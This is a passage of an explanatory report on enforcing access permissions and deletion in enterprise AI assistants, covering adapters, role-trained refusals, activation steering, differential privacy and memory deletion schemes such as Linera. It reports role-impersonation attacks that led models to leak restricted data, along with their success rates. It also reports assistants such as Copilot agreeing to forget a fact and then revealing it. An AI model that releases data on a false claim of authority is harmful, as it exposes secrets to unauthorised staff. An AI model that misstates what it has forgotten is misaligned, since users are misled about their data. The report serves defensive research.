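Some permission changes require no retraining. If the company takes Ben off the memo's reader list, the software can switch him to Carla's adapter. But if only one document in a large domain gets a new reader list, that document no longer belongs in the domain, and engineers have to retrain every adapter trained on it.

Lazier, Dhar and colleagues (2025), in *AC-LoRA*, avoid preparing the combinations. Their system keeps one adapter for each permissioned dataset, along with embeddings of the documents behind it. For each question, it selects adapters that the user is permitted to use and whose documents resemble the question. The similarity scores also determine how much each adapter contributes. In their tests on two datasets, this method matched or exceeded other ways of mixing adapters, which don't necessarily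 keep the datasets isolated.

The system can also tell users when they don't have access to the most relevant adapter. This helps if Carla needs to request access to a technical manual. But if she asks about the competitor and gets the same message, she learns that the company has restricted files about it.

Mixing adapters also has a drawback for people who are allowed to read everything. Suppose the memo gives the discount the company will offer after the merger, and the price list gives the current price. Ana asks for the new price, which neither file contains. *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* tested questions like this, which need facts from two separate training sets, and found that averaging or selecting adapters often fails to combine them. An adapter trained on both files might do better.

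### Training a model to refuse

Training one model on all the restricted data, and teaching it to respond according to who is asking, is cheaper than training several models. But the model's weights then contain all the secrets, and only its training to refuse keeps them from users who lack permission.

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues tested this with two fictional organisations of 20 roles each. They put the user's role before every request, and trained some models to decide whether to grant access and others to write the answer or refusal directly.

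The best models that only decided whether to grant access were right about 90% of the time. But the most accurate model on one type of data still accepted 19% of unauthorised requests, and the most accurate on the other type accepted 25%. The models that wrote answers directly accepted between 24% and 50% of unauthorised requests.

Nearly all the models could reject roles that didn't exist in the organisation. They did much worse when real employees asked for something above their level, which is the case that matters in an office. The models that wrote answers refused only 50% to 76% of those requests.

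Users can also lie about their role. When requests began with phrases such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this", one model that decides access resisted 70% of them, and 87% after the researchers added similar attacks to its training. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, makes lying harder by having software add a subtle signal to each authorised user's query and training the model to release sensitive information only if the signal is present. Users can't just type the signal themselves, but the model must still have learned to apply the rule in every case.

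Almheiri and colleagues didn't find a way to add or change roles after training. If a company reorganises its departments, it may have to retrain the adapter.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested models on database questions, where a program can determine the correct decision. The model saw the user's permissions and had to write a query or refuse. The study compared GPT-4o-mini alone, GPT-4o-mini with a second copy checking its queries, and Mistral-7B fine-tuned to respect permissions. The table shows how often each system allowed a query it should have refused. Short policies averaged about 2,700 characters, medium ones about 8,000 and long ones about 22,700.

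| System | Short policies | Medium policies | Long policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, shown examples | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| Second model checks the query | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The 40% figure is approximate at best, because the other scores reported for that test are inconsistent with one another. But the fine-tuned model also did much worse on kinds of databases it hadn't trained on, where its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.93 to 0.66. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then printed the query anyway.

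In an actual database these mistakes might do little harm, because the database can check the permissions again and reject the query. A fine-tuned model has no such second check, and the answer is already in its weights, so a wrong decision about permissions can disclose it.

### Steering the model's activations

Other researchers intervene while the model is running. Each layer of a model produces lists of numbers called *activations*, which later layers turn into words. When the prompt describes a different level of access, the activations for the same question change in a fairly regular way.

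Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, use this regularity to steer the answer. Let h be the activations at one layer. A learned matrix R picks out a small number of directions that are sensitive to permissions, giving z = Rh. The system replaces z with a version z̃ that it has learned for the user's permission level, and puts the change back:

h′ = h + αRᵀ(z̃ − z).

Here α sets the strength of the correction. If the correction is too weak, restricted details get through, and if it is too strong, the model also loses information the user is allowed to know.

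Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on questions about medical-system documents, with four roles and four permission levels for each. With PERMIT, none of Llama-3.1-8B's answers leaked restricted information, compared with 9.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, 2.5% of answers leaked with PERMIT and 42.2% with the prompt alone. When users tried to override the rules, for example by pretending to be an administrator, the Llama version leaked in 1.0% of cases. Quality fell only slightly. The researchers say PERMIT offers no formal security guarantee and should supplement existing access control, not replace it.

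*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that needs no training. The method averages the activations for sample questions from each department to get an "anchor". When an employee asks a question, the system measures how far the activations are from that employee's anchor. If the distance is small, it answers normally, and if the distance is large, it refuses. Otherwise, it moves the activations towards the employee's anchor and away from the others.

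Attacks in which users impersonated another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% when the prompt stated the rules. But an employee can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 61%. The tests covered single questions, not conversations, and the main measure of ordinary leaks counted restricted terms, so it could miss a paraphrase.

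Neither study tested secrets that a model had learned during fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues put the restricted text in the context, and Zhang and colleagues did not change the models' original weights. A fact that training has spread through the weights might be harder to suppress.

### Leaving restricted data out of the weights

A company can avoid most of these problems by not training on the memo at all. Wutschitz and colleagues make this case using a property called *non-interference*. Let D be all the company's documents, and let D_U be the ones that every user in a group U may read. A system f satisfies non-interference if, for any question x and any set of answers S,

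Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S] whenever D_U = D′_U.

Changing documents that the group can't read doesn't change the probability of any answer. Carla would get the same answers whether the offer in the memo was $52 or $58 per share, or the memo didn't exist.

Two designs have this property. Engineers can train a separate model on D_U for each group, or they can keep restricted data out of the weights and search D_U when someone asks a question. Wutschitz and colleagues compared the two designs by measuring how well GPT-3 predicted the abstracts of scientific articles. They treated an article's authors as the people allowed to read it, and gave the model the first tenth of each abstract. The scores below are perplexities, so lower is better.

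| What the model could use | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| No private data | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuning on all article texts | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Search of the authors' other articles | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| Search including the article itself | 7.8 | 7.5 |

Fine-tuning one shared model on all the texts, regardless of permissions, barely improved predictions for the journal articles and worsened them for the preprints. On a sample of 50 abstracts from each collection, separate models fine-tuned for each group of authors did much better than the shared one. Search roughly matched the separate models for journal articles (8.4 against 8.5, where lower is better) and beat them for preprints (8.5 against 10.6). GPT-3 is an old model and predicting abstracts is a narrow task, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to current models or other tasks.

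Search handles permission changes better than fine-tuning does, whichever model the company uses. If the company takes Ben off the memo's list, search can leave the memo out of his results as soon as its copy of the permissions is updated, while a model trained on the memo stays the same. But search puts the memo in the context whenever Ana asks about it, so the company has to track labels on whatever the assistant then writes.

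Some companies will still want to fine-tune a model, for instance to teach it their terminology or the format of their contracts. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt et al., 2025) argues that everyone who will use the model must have access to all of its training data. A model for Ana, Ben and Carla could train on the price list but not on the memo. Microsoft uses this approach in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets organisations fine-tune models on their own data.

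This approach applies the strictest-label rule in reverse by fixing the readers first and then choosing sources to suit them. Bhatt and colleagues prefer it to cleaning up prompts, filtering outputs or adding privacy protection during training, all of which they call "fundamentally probabilistic".

### What differential privacy allows a company to claim

*Differential privacy* is the main form of privacy protection during training. The software limits how much any one unit of data, such as a record or a person's files, can change the weights, and adds random noise. A training procedure f is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and any set S of possible models,

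Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the result can depend on any one unit. The small extra term δ allows for rare cases in which the main bound fails.

Suppose the unit is a single document, δ is zero, and Carla thinks there is a 5% chance that a merger memo was in the training data. No analysis of the model can multiply her odds that the memo was included by more than e^ε.

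| ε | Largest change in the odds | Carla's belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 12.5% |
| 3 | × 20 | 51% |
| 10 | × 22,026 | 99.9% |

At ε = 0.1, the company can claim that the model would have behaved almost identically without the memo, but at ε = 10 the mathematical guarantee is practically meaningless. Wutschitz and colleagues note that values up to 10 have still stopped known attacks in practice. This evidence is useful but weaker than a guarantee, because it covers only those attacks.

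With differential privacy, someone with authority still has to decide that a given ε is good enough and then lower the model's label, which Wutschitz and colleagues treat as declassification. Only ε = δ = 0 gives full non-interference, which requires the model to learn nothing from the restricted data. Jayaraman and colleagues reject differential privacy for access control because, in their view, a system either enforces permissions or doesn't.

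A larger problem is that companies repeat their secrets across documents, while the guarantee covers only one unit at a time. If the offer price appears in k documents, the bound for all of them together is e^(kε). With ε = 1 and ten emails about the price, the table row for ε = 10 applies.

Engineers can treat all of one person's data as a single unit, which would cover ten emails from Ana. But Ben, the lawyers and the bankers also wrote about the price. With a deal team of 30 people, even ε = 0.1 for each person becomes ε = 3 for the group. Removing duplicate documents helps only with copies, not with the same fact restated in different words. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that data about people who work together may contain large groups unknown to whoever trains the model.

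Repeated training also weakens the guarantee. If the company trains a new model on the same files every month with ε = 1, the combined bound for ten releases can reach ε = 10.

Differential privacy therefore works better for general patterns, such as how the company words its contracts, than for particular facts. If a model protects the memo well, Ana can't reliably get the offer price from it either.

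### Synthetic data and distilled models

A company might use its fine-tuned model to generate synthetic customer records for staff who are not allowed to read the real ones. It might also use *distillation*, which here means training a smaller model on the fine-tuned model's answers. Even if engineers never train the smaller model directly on restricted documents, those documents shaped the weights that produced the answers. Both the synthetic records and the smaller model should therefore inherit the fine-tuned model's label unless someone has a good reason to lower it.

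Describing a generated record as fictional is not good grounds for lifting the restrictions on it. A model trained on a restricted merger memo and asked to invent a similar one may change the names but keep the real price. In a test by Ameur and colleagues, the small model copied many of the planted secrets exactly into its notes. A synthetic data generator should copy less often, because its task isn't to preserve facts.

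The company could plant invented secrets in its own training data and search the synthetic records for them. This can reveal a generator that leaks training data, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out paraphrased secrets or facts that can be inferred only by combining several records.

Differential privacy gives firmer grounds. If the larger model's training satisfied the bound, anything computed only from that model satisfies it with the same ε and δ, because if the model would have been almost equally likely without the memo, so would everything made from it. The company can generate a million records or distil the model ten times without weakening the guarantee.

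The guarantee no longer holds if engineers use the restricted data again, for example by putting real records in the prompt as examples or by keeping only the synthetic records that look most like real ones. The bound also covers only single units, so a price that 30 people wrote about is no safer in the synthetic data than in the model.

Adapters trained on restricted data also need careful handling, because distillation can copy what they have learned into another model. If engineers distil a model while an adapter trained on a memo containing an offer price is switched on, the smaller model may learn the price in its ordinary weights. Switching off the adapter in the larger model won't remove the price from the smaller one.

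### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the US defence department planned to train AI models on classified data. One concern was that people with different clearances might use the same model, which could then reveal information from its training data to users not cleared to see it.

Under the strictest-label rule, a model trained on the files of twenty Secret projects is open only to people cleared for all twenty, so a Secret clearance alone isn't enough to use it. Very few people may qualify, and they are unlikely to be the analysts the department wants to help.

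Separate adapters would fit the military's system of levels and categories better. The scheme Sandhu cites uses only 21 labels. If people's clearances followed the same labels, the department could train one adapter for each label on everything a person with that clearance may read. But 21 is still more than the handful of domains for which Jayaraman and colleagues consider their methods practical, and each new project would require more training.

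ISOO's notice on AI doesn't specify how agencies should label a fine-tuned model's weights. The portion markings that the 2009 executive order requires wouldn't work because weights have no portions to mark.

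## Deleting a source and everything written from it

Suppose Ana tells the assistant on Monday, "We will offer $52 per share." The assistant extracts a fact from her message ("The offer price is $52"), and that evening it writes a summary of the day. On Friday it uses the summary to update a profile entry about Ana's work. A week later, Ana decides that the price should never have been in a chat and deletes her message. The fact, the summary and the profile entry all remain because they are separate objects, and the files that store them contain further copies.

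### What one deletion leaves behind

| Remaining copy | Why it survives |
|---|---|
| Fact, summary and profile entry | A language model wrote them as new items |
| Free database pages | Many databases mark the space as reusable without overwriting the old text |
| History table | Some memory software logs the old text of every memory it changes or deletes |
| Search index | Many indexes only hide a deleted vector |
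| Backups | The company made them before the deletion |

Ameur and colleagues searched for these copies after deleting the messages that contained their 35 planted secrets. All 35 were still in the raw bytes of the database file. They also restored the hidden vectors and compared each one with the true sentence and 99 decoys that used other numbers and names. The true sentence was the closest match for 26 of the secrets.

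They then tried mem0 with its default storage on six messages, two of which contained secrets. They searched for memories about those topics and deleted every match, which removed three of the 11 memories. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but every secret was still on disk. One copy was in a history database, where mem0 writes the text of each memory it deletes. In a longer run with 60 messages, six secrets were still in that database after 20 deletions.

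Mem0 warns developers that deleting a memory doesn't remove data from conversation logs, analytics stores, uploaded files, backups or training pipelines, and that each needs its own controls. It recommends testing deletion by creating memories for a made-up user, deleting them and confirming that a search finds nothing. This is a sensible start, but a search would also have found nothing in Ameur and colleagues' six-message run.

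People can sometimes work out a secret even after every copy of it has been deleted. If one of Ana's other messages says that the offer is a third above the market price, and another says that the competitor's shares closed at $39, anyone who reads both can work out the $52. *MemCut* (2026) tests this with 456 secrets written by people, each accompanied by ordinary messages that never state it. After the message that discloses a secret is deleted, someone who reads the ordinary messages together may still be able to work it out, even if the assistant can no longer answer a question about it.

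### How often deleted facts return

Research on agents has concentrated on remembering. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 66 touch on forgetting it and 27 on rollback, which means undoing what an agent did because of a bad record. Presumably fewer than 66 present designs that pass a deletion on to summaries and embeddings, because the survey counted any work that touches on forgetting.

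Many of the designs that do forget make old memories less prominent over time, but the memories stay in storage and the right query can still retrieve them. Others let the user delete a visible memory but keep what was derived from it. Some other designs keep a permanent, signed log of every change, which helps auditors but makes deletion impossible.

In the *HEAMS* benchmark, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested agents with 100 requests to forget a fact. A request succeeded only if the agent knew the fact beforehand and no longer revealed it afterwards. MilaMem, the researchers' own prototype, succeeded 47% of the time and Letta 19%. Mem0, HippoRAG 2 (a graph-based system) and a baseline that puts the recent history in the context all scored 0%.

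Those zeros are partly due to the test. The baseline has no delete operation, Mem0 has one that the researchers' connection didn't expose, and HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only when given its exact text. MilaMem's 47% measures how often facts disappeared from answers, not from storage, because MilaMem hides a memory from search but keeps it in a raw log.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a higher standard with 135 requests to forget in 50 long dialogues. Each request covered a single fact, a whole category, a period of time or a conclusion that the user had never stated. Each dialogue had a control version with small talk in place of the request, so a system couldn't get credit for forgetting something it had never stored. The benchmark also checked whether unrelated memories survived, whether the system could still learn a similar fact, and whether simple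 attacks such as role play or yes-or-no guessing recovered the deleted information.

No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. They either left the information recoverable or deleted far more than the user had asked. In GateMem's office tests with GPT-5.4, by contrast, systems failed to forget in less than 15% of cases. The difference is probably due more to the benchmarks' standards than to the systems, since a request can fail in several ways in the stricter benchmark.

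A leftover can also spread again when the agent next writes to memory. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) can detect this because it compares the stored memory before a deletion, after it, and after the agent writes something new.

### Deciding what to delete

If software deletes only Ana's message, the price remains in anything written from it. But she may lose useful notes that other messages support if the software deletes everything with any connection to hers. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) also points out this risk.

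Biringa, Yannul and colleagues (2026), in *Stashbird*, address this by counting support. Their system splits conversations into episodes and extracts people, things and the relations between them. For each relation r it stores the set P(r) of episodes that support it. When a user deletes episode d, the software goes through these steps:

1. It removes d from the support set of every affected relation, so P(r) becomes P(r) \ {d}.
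2. If P(r) is now empty, it deletes the relation from the graph and the search index. Otherwise, it keeps the relation.
3. It does the same for people and things, except that one with no support left stays as a bare node if it still connects others.
4. It takes the summaries of affected groups out of search until a language model has rewritten them.

If Ana also mentioned the price on Wednesday, then P(price) = {Monday, Wednesday}. After she deletes Monday's message, the assistant keeps the price because Wednesday's message still supports it. This is correct if Ana only wanted to remove one message, but not if she wanted the assistant to forget the price. A company would have to let users choose between the two.

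Biringa and colleagues tested Stashbird on 263 deletions. It removed every relation that had lost all its support and kept the rest. Deleting only the episode left all the unsupported relations in place, while deleting every affected record removed still-supported relations 481 times. But the researchers supplied the facts and the links to their sources, so the test covers Stashbird's bookkeeping, not whether a language model would link each fact to the right episodes.

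Stashbird also doesn't change its running summary of the conversation or the saved checkpoint from which it resumes. If the summary contains the offer price, Stashbird reloads the summary at the next update, and the language model could extract the price as a new fact.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) takes a stricter approach with a system called DeLLM. When a user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes the message's closure under sound lineage, which means every reply that had the message in its context, every reply that had one of those replies in its context, and so on.

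In an ordinary chat, each reply usually has the previous exchange in its context, so under this rule, deleting the first message would delete the whole conversation. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model at most five earlier messages, chosen because their embeddings are close to the new question's. Most replies then depend on only a few messages.

In one test, users deleted 40 facts about two invented authors. The table shows how many questions the model, GPT-4.1 nano, answered correctly about those authors.

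| System | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, with a request to forget | 75% | 70% |
| DeLLM | 95% | 27.5% |
| No memory at all | 32.5% | 32.5% |

After the deletion, DeLLM did no better on the deleted facts than a model that had never seen them and was guessing. Its accuracy on facts about other authors rose slightly, from 83.5% to 89.3%. When Ohrimenko asked GPT-5 nano to forget the facts but left them in its context, the model's accuracy on them rose from 89% to 95%, probably because each request to forget a fact repeated it.

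Deleting messages that resemble the request is simpler, but it removes too much. On a set of personal facts, matching DeLLM's deletion rate this way reduced accuracy on the facts users wanted to keep from 100% to 25.8%.

DeLLM has no record that two messages Ana typed herself are related, since neither was in the other's context. If she describes the price in different words on Wednesday, the software has to find that message by its meaning, which is error-prone. DeLLM also doesn't handle summaries yet. When a user deletes a message that a summary covers, Ohrimenko proposes regenerating the summary from the remaining messages, but hasn't built this.

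### Withdrawing and rebuilding derivatives

Other work supports rebuilding. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that deleting only the original record removed no more of the information from summaries than deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary from cleaned input, deleting the summary, and replacing the affected part with a redaction marker each removed the information completely.

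The order of repairs matters when derived items depend on one another. If software rewrites Ana's profile entry while the old summary is still available, the model may copy the price back into the entry. Ding and colleagues' MemoRepair method avoids this by withdrawing everything derived from the deleted source before repairing anything. It restores a rebuilt item only after checking it, and only if the items it depends on are already valid. In Ana's case, the summary and the profile entry disappear at once, and the new summary returns before the new profile entry. The method requires a complete record of what was derived from what, which a system lacks if it has merged notes without recording their sources.

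ForgetAgent deletes an item from each layer of an agent's memory and issues a receipt. Ameur and colleagues object that this works only if the storage system keeps no copies afterwards. If last night's backup still contains a summary of the item, the receipt doesn't stop anyone from reading that summary.

Even with good lineage, a rebuilt item can be wrong. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates *detection*, noticing that an item is out of date, from *repair*, producing the correct new value. It uses synthetic personal records from which an assistant derives items such as "my important contacts", defined as the people with at least a certain number of meetings in a recent period. The list may need to change if the user deletes or changes records, or changes the definition.

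Let m be the share of changed items that the system fails to notice, r the share of its repairs that are correct, and a the share of unnoticed items for which its answer happens to be correct anyway. The share of changed items that it gets right is then

(1 − m)r + ma.

When a user changed a definition, a memory system that never checked for changes got 7.5% of the affected items right. Another system noticed nearly every change and asked a language model for new values, but it got only 6.7% right because most of the model's repairs were wrong. Across four open-weight models, the model's repairs were correct for at most 25% of the items that depended on such definitions, while recomputing those items with ordinary code got at least 91% right. After deletions, detection improved accuracy by 5 to 26 percentage points more when code did the repair than when a model did.

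If the model no longer has the offer price in its context, a bad repair makes the new summary less accurate but can't put the price back. Secrecy therefore depends more on noticing which items need repair. Xu and colleagues found that relying on the records the model had cited missed records that became relevant later. Tracking every change in a whole source, such as the calendar, missed less but also discarded almost every item that was still correct.

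### Linera: destroying a key instead of every copy

All of these methods require finding the copies, and a company may be unable to edit its old backups. Encryption can avoid both problems, because destroying a key makes every copy of the encrypted text unreadable, wherever it is. But if each item has an independent key, destroying the key to Ana's message leaves the summary readable.

Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues published in November 2026, computes the key of each derivative from the keys of its parents. Let S be the system's current secret state, and give each item o a random tag t. A function F turns the state and a tag into a key. For a source, the key is

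k(o) = F(S, t(o)).

For a derivative with parents p₁, …, pₘ, it is

k(o) = H(k(p₁), …, k(pₘ), F(S, t(o))),

where H is a one-way function, so nobody can compute its output without having every input. Suppose that Ana sent two messages on Monday, one with the price and one about Thursday's meeting. Linera then works as follows:

1. It computes a separate key for each message from S.
2. It computes the summary's key from both message keys and the summary's own value of F.
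3. It computes the profile entry's key from the summary's key and the profile entry's own value of F.
4. When Ana deletes the price message, it changes S so that nobody can compute that message's key any more. The summary's key is then impossible to compute, and so is the profile entry's.

The meeting message stays readable because its key doesn't depend on the price message. Linera doesn't have to find the summary or the profile entry, and the copies in last night's backup become unreadable too. Because each derivative has its own value of F, Ana can also delete a faulty summary without deleting the messages it was written from.

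Changing S so that it loses exactly one key requires a *puncturable* function. Linera builds one from a tree of random-looking numbers called seeds. The seed at the top generates two seeds below it, each of those generates two more, and the seeds at the bottom are the values of F. The function that generates them is one-way, so nobody can compute a seed from the seeds below it.

With tags of three binary digits, the tree has eight seeds at the bottom, from 000 to 111. To delete 101, Linera discards the top seed and keeps three others: the seed for all tags starting with 0, the seed for those starting with 11, and the seed for 100. These can generate the other seven bottom seeds but not 101. Linera's tags have 32 digits, so each deletion adds at most 32 seeds. After 100 deletions the secret state took up about 95 KiB, and with a million stored items a deletion took about nine milliseconds.

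Linera treats embeddings the same way. It encrypts the vectors in small groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all the items in it. After a deletion, Linera rebuilds the group without the erased items, and older copies become unreadable.

Ameur and colleagues prove that an attacker who has every file the system ever wrote and the system's current keys learns nothing about the content of a deleted item or its derivatives. The proof doesn't cover an attacker with an older copy of S. If the nightly backup includes the key file, restoring the backup makes the price readable again, so the company has to store S separately, for example in a hardware security module. The lineage graph is also unencrypted, so an attacker can see that Ana deleted something and how many derivatives it had.

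The researchers tested Linera on the 71 secrets they had planted in ten long conversations, and used Qwen2.5-7B to write the memories. The model copied 60 of the secrets exactly into at least one derivative. The researchers then deleted the messages that contained the secrets and simulated an attacker who had every file and the current keys. They counted a secret as recovered if they found its exact text, identified it from a vector, or found a readable derivative that mentioned its topic.

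| Deletion method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| One key per object | 67 |
| Linera with attributed lineage | 13, by topic only |
| Linera with sound lineage | 0 |

Giving each object its own key removed the leftovers of the original messages from the files, but barely reduced the total because the model had already copied most of the secrets elsewhere. The zero follows from the proof if the lineage is complete. A tool that reads the memory without going through Linera's software would make the lineage incomplete.

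### How much a deletion erases

Under sound lineage, Linera also erases derivatives that contain nothing from the deleted message. In the smaller test with 35 secrets, Linera erased 526 items under sound lineage and 56 under attributed lineage. Deleting a single message erased 58 derivatives on average.

How many derivatives survive depends mainly on how many source messages each one has. Suppose users delete a random share p of all messages, and a derivative has f source messages behind it, including those it draws on through earlier summaries. It survives only if none of them is among the deleted messages. Each source message survives with probability 1 − p, so if the deletions are independent, the derivative survives with probability

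(1 − p)^f.

If p = 1% and f = 4, the chance of survival is 0.99⁴, or about 96%, so deletion erases about 4% of such derivatives. If f = 100, the chance of survival is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so deletion erases about 63%.

In the test with 71 secrets, Ameur and colleagues compared two ways of writing memories. In the first, the model read a whole session along with earlier memories that the software had retrieved. Each derivative had an average of 181.5 source messages, and deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derivatives. In the second, the model read only four messages at a time and no earlier memories. The average fell to 3.8 source messages per derivative, and deleting 1% of the messages erased 3.8% of the derivatives.

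The formula predicts the 3.8% almost exactly. But putting f = 181.5 into it gives a loss of about 84%, well above the measured 73.0%. The estimate is too high because f varies a lot between derivatives, and the average of (1 − p)^f is higher than (1 − p)^f at the average f. Suppose half the derivatives have 20 source messages and half have 340, for an average of 180. About 82% of the first half and 3% of the second survive, so deletion erases about 57% of all derivatives. If every derivative had 180 source messages, it would erase 84%.

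When Ameur and colleagues applied the formula to each derivative's own f and averaged the results, it predicted a loss of 77.2%. The remaining difference may be due to chance. They used only three random selections of messages, and many derivatives share the same sources, so a single selection can spare or destroy a large group of them.

Losing derivatives makes the assistant's answers worse, but regenerating the derivatives can restore answer quality. After each deletion, the same model rewrote the affected memories from the surviving messages. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which measure word overlap between the assistant's answer and the correct one. They cover only questions whose evidence survived.

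| Memories written from | Messages deleted | Before deletion | After deletion | After regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 1% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Whole sessions | 10% | 27.8 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
| Four messages at a time | 1% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |
| Four messages at a time | 10% | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

When the model wrote memories from whole sessions, deleting 1% of the messages meant rewriting the memories of 169 of the 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. When it wrote them from four messages at a time, it had to rewrite the memories of only 57 four-message windows.

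Ameur and colleagues therefore advise developers to give the model a small context when it writes memories. Small contexts produced better answers even before any deletion, although this may not hold for larger models, which handle long contexts better. However, a note written from four messages can't connect something Ana said on Monday with something she said on Friday. Small contexts are also riskier without Linera, because the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets exactly when it read four messages at a time, compared with 60 when it read whole sessions.

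An existing memory system may need changes before it can use this advice. With Linera connected to mem0, forgetting two messages left only one of 11 memories readable, because mem0 shows its model the last ten messages each time. In the longer test, three of 130 memories remained readable.

### Deleting chats in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Consumer assistants offer simpler controls. Ohrimenko shows how these can fail in three products:

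- In ChatGPT, a user shared a fact and asked the assistant to forget it, but the fact came up again in the next exchange.
- In Microsoft Copilot, a user removed a fact from the saved memories and Copilot agreed not to retain it. Copilot then referred to it again, because it was still in the chat history.
- In Gemini, a user deleted the individual messages that mentioned Paris, but later replies still revealed where the user lived.

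These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often deletion fails. OpenAI tells users that removing information may require deleting every chat in which they shared or referred to it. Ding and colleagues note that ChatGPT's saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps must each be deleted separately. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, keeps its memory in files that users can easily inspect and edit directly, but they still have to find each note that repeats the deleted information.

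Companies may keep their own records of a chat after the user deletes it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic told users that a deleted chat disappeared from view at once and from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions for purposes such as security and legal obligations. Google said that it disconnected Gemini chats seen by human reviewers from the user's account and could keep them for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

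The legal exception applied on May 13, 2025, when a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted the chats as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. The company's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep data it had already set aside.

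During those months, a user could delete a chat and see it disappear while OpenAI kept a copy for the lawsuit. Linera wouldn't have changed this, because a company under such an order would have to preserve the keys as well as the encrypted chats.

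## Removing deleted data from a trained model

Linera can make every stored copy of the offer price unreadable, but it can't change a model that engineers have already trained on Ana's message.

Whether the company must do anything about the weights depends partly on whether the law treats them as still containing the data. The offer price is mainly a matter for the company's own policies and contracts, because it is neither personal data nor copyrighted text. But suppose the company also fine-tuned the model on customer service emails. In one, Dora, a customer in Vienna, explained that she had paid late because she was having chemotherapy. She now asks the company to erase what it holds about her.

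### When weights count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, but not anonymous information. In 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national privacy regulators, whether a trained model always counts as anonymous. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it doesn't, because training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the weights in a mathematical form and someone may be able to extract it. Regulators therefore have to assess each model separately.

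A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone with direct access to the model could extract that person's data or that a user could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, so an internal model may need less testing than one that anyone can download. The EDPB adds that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

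The company's model would probably fail this test, given how many training texts Jayaraman and colleagues' attacks recognised in fine-tuned models. Those attacks didn't extract any text, but a company that wants to call its model anonymous has to show that the risks of recognition and extraction are both insignificant.

The answer may also depend on who holds the model. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft published for consultation in July 2026, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. But a contractor that handles data on a company's behalf has to judge whether the data is anonymous from the company's perspective. A contractor hired to fine-tune the company's model therefore can't treat Dora's email as anonymous just because it doesn't know who she is.

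California's AB 1008, in effect since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, instead named "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The final wording refers to what a system can output rather than what its weights contain, so it is unclear whether a company could escape the law by blocking certain outputs. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, also finds that the law introduces ambiguities about language models.

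### Erasing data and telling recipients

Article 17 of the GDPR gives Dora a right to erasure if, for example, the company no longer needs her data, she withdraws the consent it relied on, or it used the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, such as for data the company needs for a legal claim. The company normally has a month to respond. Her request covers the email and other copies, such as the training file, and it also covers the model's weights unless the model is anonymous.

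Article 19 requires the company to tell everyone who received the data from it that the data has been erased, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Dora asks who the recipients are, the company must tell her. The EDPB points out that the duty to notify recipients may apply between a model's developer and another organisation that uses the model. If the company had given its fine-tuned model to a subsidiary, it might have to notify the subsidiary. It can do that only if it has recorded who received the model. This record traces lineage forward from the model, whereas labelling the model requires tracing lineage back to its source data.

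Regulators can also order erasure themselves when a company has used data unlawfully. They can require the company to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. They must consider whether the order is proportionate, taking into account its cost and whether retraining would solve the problem. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier violation shouldn't affect the model's later use.

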